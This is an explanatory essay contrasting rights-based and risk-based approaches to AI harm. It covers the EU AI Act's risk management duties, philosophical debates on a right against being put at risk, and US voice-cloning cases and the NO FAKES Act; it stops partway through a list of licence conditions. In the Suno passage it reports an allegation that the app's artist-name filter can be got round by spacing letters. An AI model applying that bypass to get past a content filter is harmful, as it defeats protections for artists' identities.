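# Rights-based and risk-based approaches to AI harm, and what each requires of developers

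## What is the difference between treating an AI harm as a rights violation and as a risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people by, for example, imitating a singer's voice without her agreement or rejecting qualified job applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Lawmakers, courts and companies describe such harms in two main ways. A rights-based approach treats the harm as a wrong to an identifiable person, who has a claim against whoever caused it. A risk-based approach treats the harm as an event with a probability and a severity, spread over many people, and somebody has a duty to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

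Many laws combine the two approaches. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation governing AI products, aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety (Article 1). *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) describes the law as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and warns that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Those differences matter both to the developer, who builds an AI model or system and makes it available (the Act's word is "provider"), and to the deployer, who uses the system in their own work, as an employer does when screening applicants.

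### Rights, authorization and remedy

Here, a right is a claim that corresponds to someone else's duty. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed the standard analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty may be to refrain from an act. If a singer has a right that nobody sell imitations of her voice, every company has a duty to her not to sell them.

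Some duties are not owed to anyone in particular. The encyclopedia's example is the moral duty of rich people to give to charity. A rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly, but no specific person can complain of losing a gift. By contrast, a company that sells the singer's voice against her will has wronged her, and normally owes her an apology and compensation.

The singer can also release the company from its duty. Hohfeld called this ability a power, and people use it when they invite a neighbour onto their land or sign a licence. Authorization is permission, from the right holder or sometimes from the law itself, that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. It need not change the product, so one of two identical voice recordings can be wrongful because the singer agreed only to the other.

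Sometimes a person has good reason to override someone else's right. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed calling such a right "infringed" and keeping "violated" for unjustified cases. In the usual example, a starving man eats a pie from a window sill. He may have been entitled to eat it, but he should still apologise to the owner and pay for it if he can. Other philosophers reply that the owner's right never covered pies needed by the starving, though they then have trouble explaining why he owes her anything. Lawyers don't keep to this distinction and speak of copyright "infringement" even when there is no justification. A remedy is what the right holder can obtain afterwards, such as an order to stop or a sum of money.

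### Risk, mitigation and what remains

Article 3(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), notes that a mathematician would multiply the likelihood of an event by the measurable loss it causes. The Act does not require this calculation, which would be hard to do for a loss of privacy or dignity.

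Kaminski, an American law professor, also lists what changes when lawmakers treat a harm as a risk. The law of harm usually deals with injuries that have already happened, while risk involves injuries that may happen. Risk analysis concerns populations and systems rather than individuals, so a large collective benefit can obscure a severe injury to one person. People also accept risks for the sake of gains, whereas they try to avoid danger. Risk regulation often does not compensate the people it fails to protect.

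A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Article 9 of the Act turns these ideas into duties for high-risk systems, the categories that carry the Act's fullest set of duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Article 9* text, consolidated in July 2026, requires the developer first to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The developer must then eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate and give deployers information and, if necessary, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 contains no figure for "acceptable" and does not specify who decides, but the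 developer runs the process, so it makes the first judgement. A commentator on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) called this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

"Risk-based" also has an administrative meaning. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains that under the AI Act a higher risk brings stricter regulation. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) uses this meaning when it contrasts risk-based law, which adjusts its demands to the level of risk, with rights-based law, which sets rules that apply whatever the level. Both meanings apply to developers under the Act, which first sorts products by risk and then requires developers of high-risk products to reduce the risks they find.

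The two approaches come from different parts of the law. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people have natural rights to "life, liberty, and estate", and the American and French revolutionaries wrote such rights into their political declarations. Property law added the model of an owner who can exclude others or let them in, and privacy and human rights law extended protection to private life and, in the EU, to personal data. Risk regulation comes more from insurance, food safety and environmental law. Kaminski's early example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to US food law that banned, at any level, additives shown to be possible causes of cancer. American agencies developed quantitative risk assessment between the 1960s and the 1980s, and US environmental law came to require impact statements before large projects. The AI Act draws on the EU's product safety rules.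 Risk regulation can be very strict, as the Delaney Clause shows, but the versions lawmakers have chosen for AI mostly try to fix a technology so that people can keep using it.

### Two things called "rights-based"

The phrase "rights-based" covers two kinds of protection, and they ask different things of a developer.

Some rights let the holder control use by granting or refusing permission. Copyright mostly works this way, as does the right of publicity, which is found mainly in US state law and covers commercial use of a person's name, image or voice. A developer who wants to use something protected by such a right needs the holder's permission, and a refusal normally settles the matter unless the law makes an exception.

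The EU guarantees fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Governments may limit most of these rights without each holder's consent, but only under the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter (European Union, 2012). A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights and freedoms of others. *Limitations of Fundamental Rights in EU Law* argues that such limits are for exceptional cases only.

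The right to protection of personal data does not let people veto every use of their data. Article 8 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows organisations to process data with the person's consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". A developer who relies on a basis other than consent needs a justification that a regulator or court would accept.

A long-standing philosophical dispute about rights helps distinguish the two kinds of protection. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, while interest theorists hold that it protects something good for its holder, whether or not she can waive it. A licence to use a voice fits the will theory well. An infant's right not to be tortured fits only the interest theory, because an infant cannot control anyone's duties. Protection from discrimination also looks more like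 a safeguard for an interest than a permission the holder can give or withhold.

Weighing a limit on a fundamental right against the limit's purpose can closely resemble weighing a risk against a benefit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses this similarity to reconcile the Act's formula for risk with its protection of rights, though critics doubt that a level of risk can capture harm to a right.

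### Property rules and liability rules

When the law has decided that somebody holds a right, it must still choose how to protect it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the classic account of three ways to do so. Under a property rule, others may take what the holder has only by buying it from her at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without her agreement if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. A rule of inalienability forbids the sale altogether. For example, people may not sell themselves into slavery.

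Calabresi and Melamed explained the need for liability rules with an imaginary piece of land, Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in all, to turn the land into a park. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may fail because some owners will hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and some citizens will understate what the park is worth to them and hope that others pay. Under a liability rule, a public body sets the price and imposes it, which avoids both problems. Accidents call for a liability rule for a similar reason, because a driver cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone he might injure.

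The drawback of a liability rule is that the official price may be wrong for the person who receives it. An owner with a sentimental attachment to his land gets only its market value when it is taken. A singer who would not have lent her voice to an advertisement at any price would be in the same position.

The argument applies quite directly to AI. A company that wants one famous voice knows whom to ask, so it can easily follow a property rule. A company that collects web pages about millions of strangers faces the Guidacre problem of bargaining with many separate owners, but on a vast scale, and most of those owners don't know that anyone wants to buy.

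### One filter, counted two ways

Suppose a voice service makes 1,000,000 clips a month, and 5,000 of them impersonate real people without their permission. The developer adds a filter that blocks 90% of the impersonations, which stops 4,500 clips and lets 500 through.

Judged as a risk, the filter is a large success because it cuts impersonations from 0.5% of requests to 0.05%. Risk in the AI Act's sense also depends on severity. If an impersonation costs its victim €200 on average, the monthly loss falls from €1,000,000 to €100,000, but only if the filter catches serious and trivial cases equally well. If it mostly catches crude fakes, and the 500 that slip past cost their victims €1,000 each, the remaining loss is €500,000 and the filter has only halved the harm. The filter may also block legitimate clips. If it blocks 1% of the 995,000 legitimate clips, it stops 9,950 of them, more than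 twice the number of impersonations it catches. The developer has to decide whether preventing those impersonations is worth blocking the legitimate clips, and whether a better filter would justify its price.

On a rights-based view, 500 people have been wronged by the end of the month, if each clip imitates a different person. The service or its users owe those 500 the same whether or not 4,500 others were spared, and none of the 500 agreed to be treated as an acceptable loss. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints" on the pursuit of good results. He rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim to minimize the total number of violations, and a filter on its own only reduces that total.

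A property rule would push the developer to refuse to clone any voice until the speaker has agreed. Some users would forge consent, so a few impersonations would still occur, and the law would have to specify whether a careful developer is liable for them. Under a liability rule, the developer could keep the service running and pay compensation. If a court valued each clip at €200, 500 clips a month would cost the developer €100,000. The 500 people would be compensated, but the developer would again be deciding by cost, comparing €100,000 a month with the price of a better filter.

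### What a developer has to ask

A developer who thinks in terms of permission starts by asking whose agreement the product needs and for which uses. The developer then asks whether those people have agreed, whether it can prove that they did, and, if not, whether some law allows the act anyway. These questions usually have a yes or no answer, though a court may have to decide it.

A developer who treats harm as a risk starts by asking what harm the product could do, how likely that harm is, and how bad it would be. The developer then asks which measures would reduce the risk, how much would remain, and whether that amount is acceptable. The answers change as users and their methods change, so Article 9 of the EU AI Act describes risk management as a continuous process that lasts for the whole life of the system.

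Four cases show how unevenly these questions fit.

- A service clones the voice of a named singer. There is one person to ask, and she can refuse.
- A developer trains a model on web pages that contain personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The people have rights, but there are millions of them and the developer has no practical way to reach most of them.
- An employer uses a system to screen job applications. Each applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination, yet the evidence of discrimination may appear only in the results for thousands of applicants taken together.
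- A general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products, might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can name the victims in advance, so there is no one whose permission the developer could seek. Whether people in that position still have a right against being put in danger is a question on which philosophers disagree.

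## Can people have a right not to be put at risk?

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never learns what happened. The neighbour has suffered no injury or fear, yet he seems to have a complaint of his own against the man. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, lists the signs that the man has infringed a right: no amount of pleasure could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him. The simplest explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

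### The paralysis problem

That explanation leads quickly to trouble:

1. People have a right that others not harm them.
2. If a person has a right that others not harm her, she also has a right that others not expose her to a risk of that harm.
3. Almost every act exposes somebody to some risk of harm. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, though the chance may be one in billions.
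4. So almost every act infringes somebody's right.
5. Nobody may infringe a right without the holder's consent.
6. So almost every act is wrong unless everyone at risk has consented.

Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because a person who accepted the conclusion could hardly do anything. Every reply involves rejecting or revising one of the argument's steps.

Extending rights from harm to risk needs a defence. A toxin might make a quarter of exposed adults seriously ill, depending on a bodily trait that nobody can test for. The other three-quarters were never going to fall ill, and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued from cases like this that a risk as such is not a harm. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) replies that duties depend on what a reasonable person would assume beforehand. A man who fires an unchecked pistol at his companion as a joke acts wrongly even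 if the magazine was empty. On this view, everyone exposed to the toxin has a complaint, including those it could never have hurt.

Other philosophers hold that risk harms people directly. Claire Finkelstein argues that it lowers their welfare, and John Oberdiek argues that it narrows their options, just as hidden traps in a field limit where people can safely walk even if nobody steps on one. In *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University project description, the philosopher Hecht points out that these accounts still have to settle how strong the right is when the risk is tiny. If it is as strong as any other right, it still forbids the everyday activities that impose such risks.

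Allowing risks that people consent to does little to make a right not to be put at risk practical. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if an activity needed the agreement of everyone it put at risk, a resident could stop her neighbour from driving through town and the neighbour could stop her from heating her house with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates".

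### Prohibition or compensation

Robert Nozick asked in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how slight a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. He considered two broad policies, prohibiting risky acts or allowing them provided that those who take the risks pay compensation.

A general prohibition on imposing risk runs into the paralysis problem, because it would outlaw ordinary activities that carry some risk. Allowing risky acts with compensation has less obvious problems. If people may injure others as long as they pay for the injury, everyone has reason to be afraid, and no single injurer pays for that general fear. Compensation also only returns victims to where they were, so the injurer keeps the whole gain from an exchange that the victim might have refused or charged more for.

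Nozick's compromise was to let people forbid an activity that is too dangerous, provided they compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. His example was a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. This principle determines who should pay for a ban, but not which risks are high enough to justify one.

### A threshold for risk

An obvious reply to the paralysis problem is to limit the right to high risks, so that playing Russian roulette on someone with an ordinary revolver would infringe it but making toast would not. Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected this proposal because she saw no clear place to draw the line. But she also disliked counting every slight risk as an infringement, which would create many trivial rights.

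Officials set thresholds for risk. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a limit of concern are lifetime risks of death of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and he stresses that people have accepted these levels without scientific proof. Speed limits are similarly arbitrary, and few people object to them, but they are a convenience for enforcing a duty to drive safely. A threshold for risk has to mark the point at which one person begins to wrong another. Nozick also saw that a minimum probability would be odd in the tradition he defended, which sets no minimum size of harm, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

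A threshold also gives strange results in some cases. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the man in the roulette case picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk to his neighbour is then 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. But as Smith notes, a bystander could still use force to stop him, and his enjoyment still does not help justify the risk.

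A limit on acceptable risk causes another problem when two risks are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may shoot someone who knows what he is doing, but not someone who is innocently unaware. Suppose the marksman may accept up to a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 6% chance of being unaware. He may then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.64%.

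Defenders of the threshold answer that it applies to each potential victim separately. Neither skier bears more than a 6% risk of a wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both. This answer handles the case of the two skiers, but it has difficulty when there are many potential victims.

### Infringements that people may commit

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts a right against every risk, however small, but holds that people may sometimes infringe rights. If a man suddenly falls ill while his neighbour is on holiday, he may take a drug from her cupboard to save his life. He infringes her right with good reason, and must compensate her later. Someone who makes toast may likewise infringe a neighbour's right by exposing her to a tiny risk of fire.

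How good the reason for imposing a risk must be depends on the burden to the right holder. McCarthy measures this burden by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of ten units of harm counts the same as a 1% chance of 100 units or a certainty of one unit. A small benefit can justify careful driving, but speeding needs a stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing a person to high levels of radiation needs her consent, because ordinarily no benefit to others would be enough. Even when the benefit is sufficient, McCarthy thinks people should normally ask first, unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking is often unduly onerous with risks, because the people affected are numerous or hard to identify.

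Smith objects that a right means little if a wish for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy suspects that this discomfort is left over from the belief that rights are absolute, and adds that we probably take small risks to large numbers of people too lightly.

In a harder case, a man can drive in the country for pleasure, which puts Jones, who lives by the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death, or he can get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The harm, the probability and the benefit are equal, yet most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, since the roulette player means to impose the risk and the driver merely foresees it. Sune Holm suggests that it depends on whether the risk is among the person's reasons for acting. Smith offers a counterexample to both proposals, in which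 a man whose toaster is broken accepts an offer of toast in return for playing the million-chamber game. He wants only toast, as he would if he used his own toaster, but he still may not play.

McCarthy must also explain why people who impose risks don't normally pay for them. If infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, every driver seems to owe money to everyone he passes. McCarthy answers that a guarantee can replace a payment. A person who bears a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 could receive $10 at once or a promise of $100 if the loss occurs. Either way, she is no worse off in prospect than if nobody had exposed her to the risk, at least if she is indifferent to gambling with such sums. The promise costs less to administer, because with a risk of one in 10,000, immediate payment would require about 10,000 times as many transactions, and somebody would have to calculate the risk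 each time.

The guarantee brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve. A person who drove or cooked with every precaution would still owe full compensation for whatever went wrong, and fear of having to pay could keep people at home almost as effectively as a ban. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* shows how to soften this result by treating a risk as imposed only when somebody has been careless. That brings the theory close to what courts do, but it gives up the claim that making toast carefully infringes a right.

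A guarantee also cannot compensate people who die. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops the cancer, no sum can make up for her early death. But she might have accepted the small extra risk beforehand for a modest payment, so paying her that amount straight away can compensate her for the risk.

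### Risk as a departure from what is normal

Smith defines risk by how normal a bad outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. Suppose the neighbour in the roulette case had died. His death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and the one under the hammer was as ordinary a place as any other. If he had died because someone next door made toast, people would ask how the fire started, why it spread and why nobody raised the alarm. Death is a normal result of Russian roulette, even when it is very improbable, just as any particular sequence of numbers is a normal result of a lottery draw.

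Smith ranks possible courses of events by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the gap in rank between the most normal course in which the act leads to the harm and the most normal course in which the act happens. The gap is zero for a death from Russian roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for a death from making toast. On this account, people have a right that others not act in ways that make harm to them too normal an outcome. Smith connects this with responsibility. The roulette player would be fully responsible for a death, while the toast-maker would share responsibility with faulty wiring or a gas leak.

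The account separates the roulette from the toast, which the other theories struggle to do, but a case about pollution shows its drawback. A man can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the one neighbour who uses it, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the risks are independent, the chance that the river option harms at least one person is about 63%. Suppose that fences and trespass laws normally keep people away from the river, but the probabilities stay the same because so many people live there. Harm to any of them would need a special explanation, so dumping in the river may infringe nobody's right, while dumping in the pond infringes one. Smith accepts this result and suggests that those who find it intolerable should base their objection on something other than rights. He also leaves room for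 a second right, against high probabilities of harm, but that would bring back the problems of a threshold.

### Reasons and social systems

Steigleder redefines the right not to be put at risk as a right not to be exposed to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason. On this view, everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that carry risks for others. A ban on all risk would protect people as potential victims by taking away their freedom to act.

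Steigleder therefore separates risks that people may generally take from risks that they generally may not. People may generally take risks of moderate or fully compensable harm that normally does not occur, such as drinking coffee over a borrowed book, unless it is an irreplaceable signed copy. They may also take risks of grave harm to individuals that they can control by taking precautions, such as those of careful driving. All other risks require a special justification. The person at risk may have given informed and voluntary consent, or someone's more important right may take priority in an emergency. The risk may also be an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone's rights better overall, in which case society must insure those who lose out.

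It is doubtful that driving fits Steigleder's account, as he partly concedes. An attentive driver can still have a burst tyre, so the driver is only "sufficiently" certain of harming nobody, and "sufficiently" functions as a probability threshold. Exhaust fumes are a different case, because one car makes no relevant difference to anyone's health but millions of cars do. Steigleder holds that only public regulation can control such a risk.

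Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. A rule that allowed any risk with a larger total benefit would allow one person to be put at risk for another's gain. A rule that required each risk to bring a net benefit to every person exposed to it would end car traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson then considers exchanges of risk. People who live near a factory whose products they never buy may use goods made near someone else's home, and a whole system of risks can leave all of them better off. But such a system might also give one class safe jobs and another class dangerous jobs that leave its members barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds, as a condition of justice, that people must receive a fair share of the advantages. He calls the proposal preliminary, and it gives little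 help to someone deciding on a single act, because the test applies to the whole system.

### Ten deaths among 100 million people

Suppose an act raises the risk of death by 1 in 10 million for each of 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose an act exposes 100 million people to a 1 in 10 million risk of death each, so that 10 deaths are expected. If people have a right only against risks above 1 in a million, this act violates nobody's right. An act that exposed a single person to a 1 in 100,000 risk would violate her right, though the expected number of deaths would be 0.00001, a millionth of the toll from the first act. Michael Huemer has objected to per-person thresholds because they favour exposing a crowd to risks just under the line over exposing one individual to a risk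 just above it.

A defender of the threshold may say that the act is wrong for some reason other than rights. That is consistent, but rights then play no part in judging a choice that will probably kill ten people. She may say instead that the ten who die have had their right against harm infringed, even if nobody's right against risk was. Then she must explain why someone almost certain to infringe about ten rights may go ahead merely because he can't identify the people who hold them. Dennis McKerlie thought that a rights theory could solve this kind of problem only by giving rights to groups, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights belong to individuals.

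Lowering the line above which a risk violates someone's rights does not help much. At 1 in 100 million, a single act could expose 8 billion people to a risk exactly at the line and cause 80 expected deaths, and more everyday acts would become violations. Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose the line stays at 1 in a million, and ten acts each add a 1 in 10 million risk of death for the same 100 million people. Each person's added risk would be about 1 in a million, still not above the line, with 100 expected deaths. An eleventh act would cross the line, but it is hard to believe that it would wrong 100 million people when the first ten had wronged nobody.

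An aggregator, who judges an act by adding up its benefits and harms, does count the ten deaths. If she values each life at €10 million, the expected loss is €100 million, or €1 per person, and the act is acceptable only if it brings more than that. But her totals don't reflect who receives the benefits. A gain of €150 million would justify the act even if all of it went to one man. It would equally justify the certain killing of ten named people, unless she considers something besides the totals.

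In Hansson's gas-leak case, a factory can either send in its only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if it sends him and 10 if it releases the gas, so minimising expected deaths means sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and infringe his rights.

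Acts with the same number of expected deaths can also pose very different dangers. An act with a 1-in-10-million chance of killing all 100 million people together puts each person at the same risk as before and again gives 10 expected deaths, but it would probably kill nobody. The aggregator has to either treat the two acts as equal or give an additional reason for fearing catastrophes.

The other theories give less definite answers. McCarthy would count 100 million slight infringements that add up to a serious objection, though he admits that philosophers have no settled account of how rights aggregate. Smith's answer would depend on how the deaths come about. If the act spreads a substance that makes some people ill in the ordinary course of events, it infringes 100 million rights, but if each death requires a strange accident, it may infringe none. Steigleder would require one of his justifications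 and insurance for the victims' families, and Hansson would ask whether those at risk share fairly in the gains.

Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, disagree about the same example. Suppose each of the 100 million gains €2 from the act and would accept the risk for €1. Before the act, everyone has reason to agree to it. Afterwards, about ten people are dead and the rest are €2 richer, which is hard to justify to the ten. Neither viewpoint is obviously right. The person deciding has only the earlier one, but he already knows roughly how many people will have a complaint later.

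### Identified and statistical victims

Societies spend much more to rescue trapped miners, who are identified victims, than to save the same number of lives through prevention. The people whom prevention saves are statistical victims, known only as a number in a forecast or a death rate. Hansson separates the ideas involved using an example of three chemicals, each of which affects 1,000 people and causes five extra cases of a fatal disease.

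- Chemical A causes a liver cancer that is almost unknown otherwise, so doctors can identify the five victims.
- Chemical B raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. The increase is visible in the statistics, but nobody can tell which five patients the chemical harmed.
- Chemical C raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which nobody can distinguish from chance.

One defence of treating identified victims differently is that they usually face greater danger. A trapped miner may be close to certain death, while each person a prevention programme protects faces a small risk, so the miner has the stronger individual claim. This is a reason to consider how concentrated a risk is, but not whether the victim is identified. An unknown person in a collapsed tunnel has as strong a claim as a known one, and all 3,000 people in Hansson's example bore the same extra risk of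 1 in 200.

Hansson offers another defence, based on relationships. People owe more to their own children than to a neighbour's, and more to the neighbour's children than to strangers. They may owe a little to any stranger they can identify, but nothing of this special kind to someone nobody has identified. Even so, Hansson considers the difference in treatment hard to defend. His argument concerns duties to help, whereas the duty not to poison people does not depend on knowing them. And the 1,000 people exposed to chemical B are all identifiable, so each could complain of the exposure even if none can prove that it made her ill.

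Identifying the victims has a more legitimate role in deciding remedies, because a court needs to know whom to compensate. Each leukaemia patient can show only a one-in-three chance that chemical B caused her illness, so a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would award her nothing, and the polluter would pay nothing for five deaths. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a rule of McCarthy's that makes the payment proportional to the polluter's share of the total risk. Under this rule, each of the 15 patients would receive a third of full compensation, and the polluter would pay the equivalent of five full awards. For chemical C, the share would be 1 in 21 for each of 105 patients, but no one could tell from the number of cases alone that the polluter owed them anything.

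## When does a developer need permission to reproduce a face or a voice?

Whether a company legally needs a famous singer's permission to clone her voice depends on which state's law applies, how recognisable the result is and what the company does with it. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would also take into account whether the company built its product to imitate particular people or to make voices in general.

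### The right of publicity

The right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name, face or voice, varies by US state. According to the National Law Review, there is no federal version, and some states have none.

The best-known case about an imitated voice, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), predates voice-cloning software. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency already had a licence from the song's copyright owner. It hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. A federal appeals court held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

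The agency had licensed the song, but the licence did not give it permission to imitate Midler's voice. Midler could not rely on California's publicity statute because the commercial used the backing singer's voice. She won under common law, which judges develop case by case. An AI model raises the same difficulty when it produces a recognisable voice without replaying any recording of the person.

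Tennessee closed that gap in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The Act protects every individual's voice, famous or not, and defines a voice to include a simulation of it. A company can also be liable for supplying software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization.

### What courts have decided about cloned voices

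Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that anonymous customers on a freelance website bought recordings from them for limited purposes such as research. They say they later found Lovo, a text-to-speech company, selling clones of their voices under invented names. New York law forbids the commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice without permission. Lovo argued that a recent amendment on digital replicas of dead people showed that the statute excluded the living. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the court disagreed because the law had covered living people before the amendment and a voice clone is a recognisable representation of someone's identity.

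The actors' copyright claims were much less successful. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the court held that copyright protects an original recording but not the qualities of the voice in it, so a new recording that merely imitates the voice does not infringe. The court also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, because the actors had not explained how the training took place, but it let them try again.

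David Greene, a former presenter on the US public radio network NPR, alleges that he sounds like the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into a conversation between two AI hosts. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) quotes his claim that the host has the same "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms". The *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026) records his allegation that Google deliberately produced the resemblance, whatever technical means it used. Google says the voice came from an actor it hired. If so, Greene is in much the same position as Midler, and his common-law claim may depend on proving that the imitation was deliberate.

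Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court on 23 July (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). He reasoned that federal copyright law did not displace Greene's state claims because they concerned the voice the product generated, not the recordings that went into it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Google suffers another legal setback*). A California judge then rejected Google's argument that the complaint stated no valid claim (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). No court has yet decided whether Google imitated his voice.

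People who object to the use of their voices in training have a less certain case if they can't point to a recognisable clone. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) covers lawsuits by book narrators and others who allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI. In the summer of 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits.

Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians are suing Suno, whose app generates songs from written prompts, under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. The case tests how far the right of publicity applies to a general product. Suno had told the public that it blocks artists' names in prompts. According to Music Business Worldwide, the musicians allege that the app accepts names and generates songs based on the artist's identity. They also allege that users can get around the filter by putting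 spaces between the letters, and that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials on how to do so.

Suno answers that the user writes the prompt, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Your voice is not a genre*). It also argues that the First Amendment protects using an artist's name to describe a style (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November, but only because the musicians had just filed a new complaint, so Suno can make the same arguments again. The new complaint added The Chicks and 15 others (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

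Courts outside the United States are reaching similar conclusions about voices. In September 2026 the Tokyo District Court considered more than 180 TikTok videos that used an AI clone of a well-known anime actor's voice. The actor lost because the videos had already disappeared, leaving nothing to remove. But The Tokyo Ticker reports that the court also set out a general rule that using a person's voice without permission to profit from its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights.

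### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give every person in the United States a federal right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. Eight Democratic and eight Republican senators introduced it in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by a unanimous vote (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*) and objected again on 17 November. The terms below come from the version the committee sent to the full Senate (U.S. Senate, 2026, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*).

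The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the individual did not perform, or in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. A remix or remaster that the copyright owner authorized does not count. On this wording, a song that only resembles a singer's style does not count either, so much of what the musicians dislike about Suno could fall outside the bill.

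The right to authorize a replica is a property right that passes to heirs. It lasts for ten years after death, and the heirs can renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years, if they keep using the voice or likeness publicly. A living person can license the right but cannot sell it outright, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the bill therefore combines a property rule with some inalienability.

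A licence from a living adult must meet several conditions:

- It is in writing, and the person has signed it herself.
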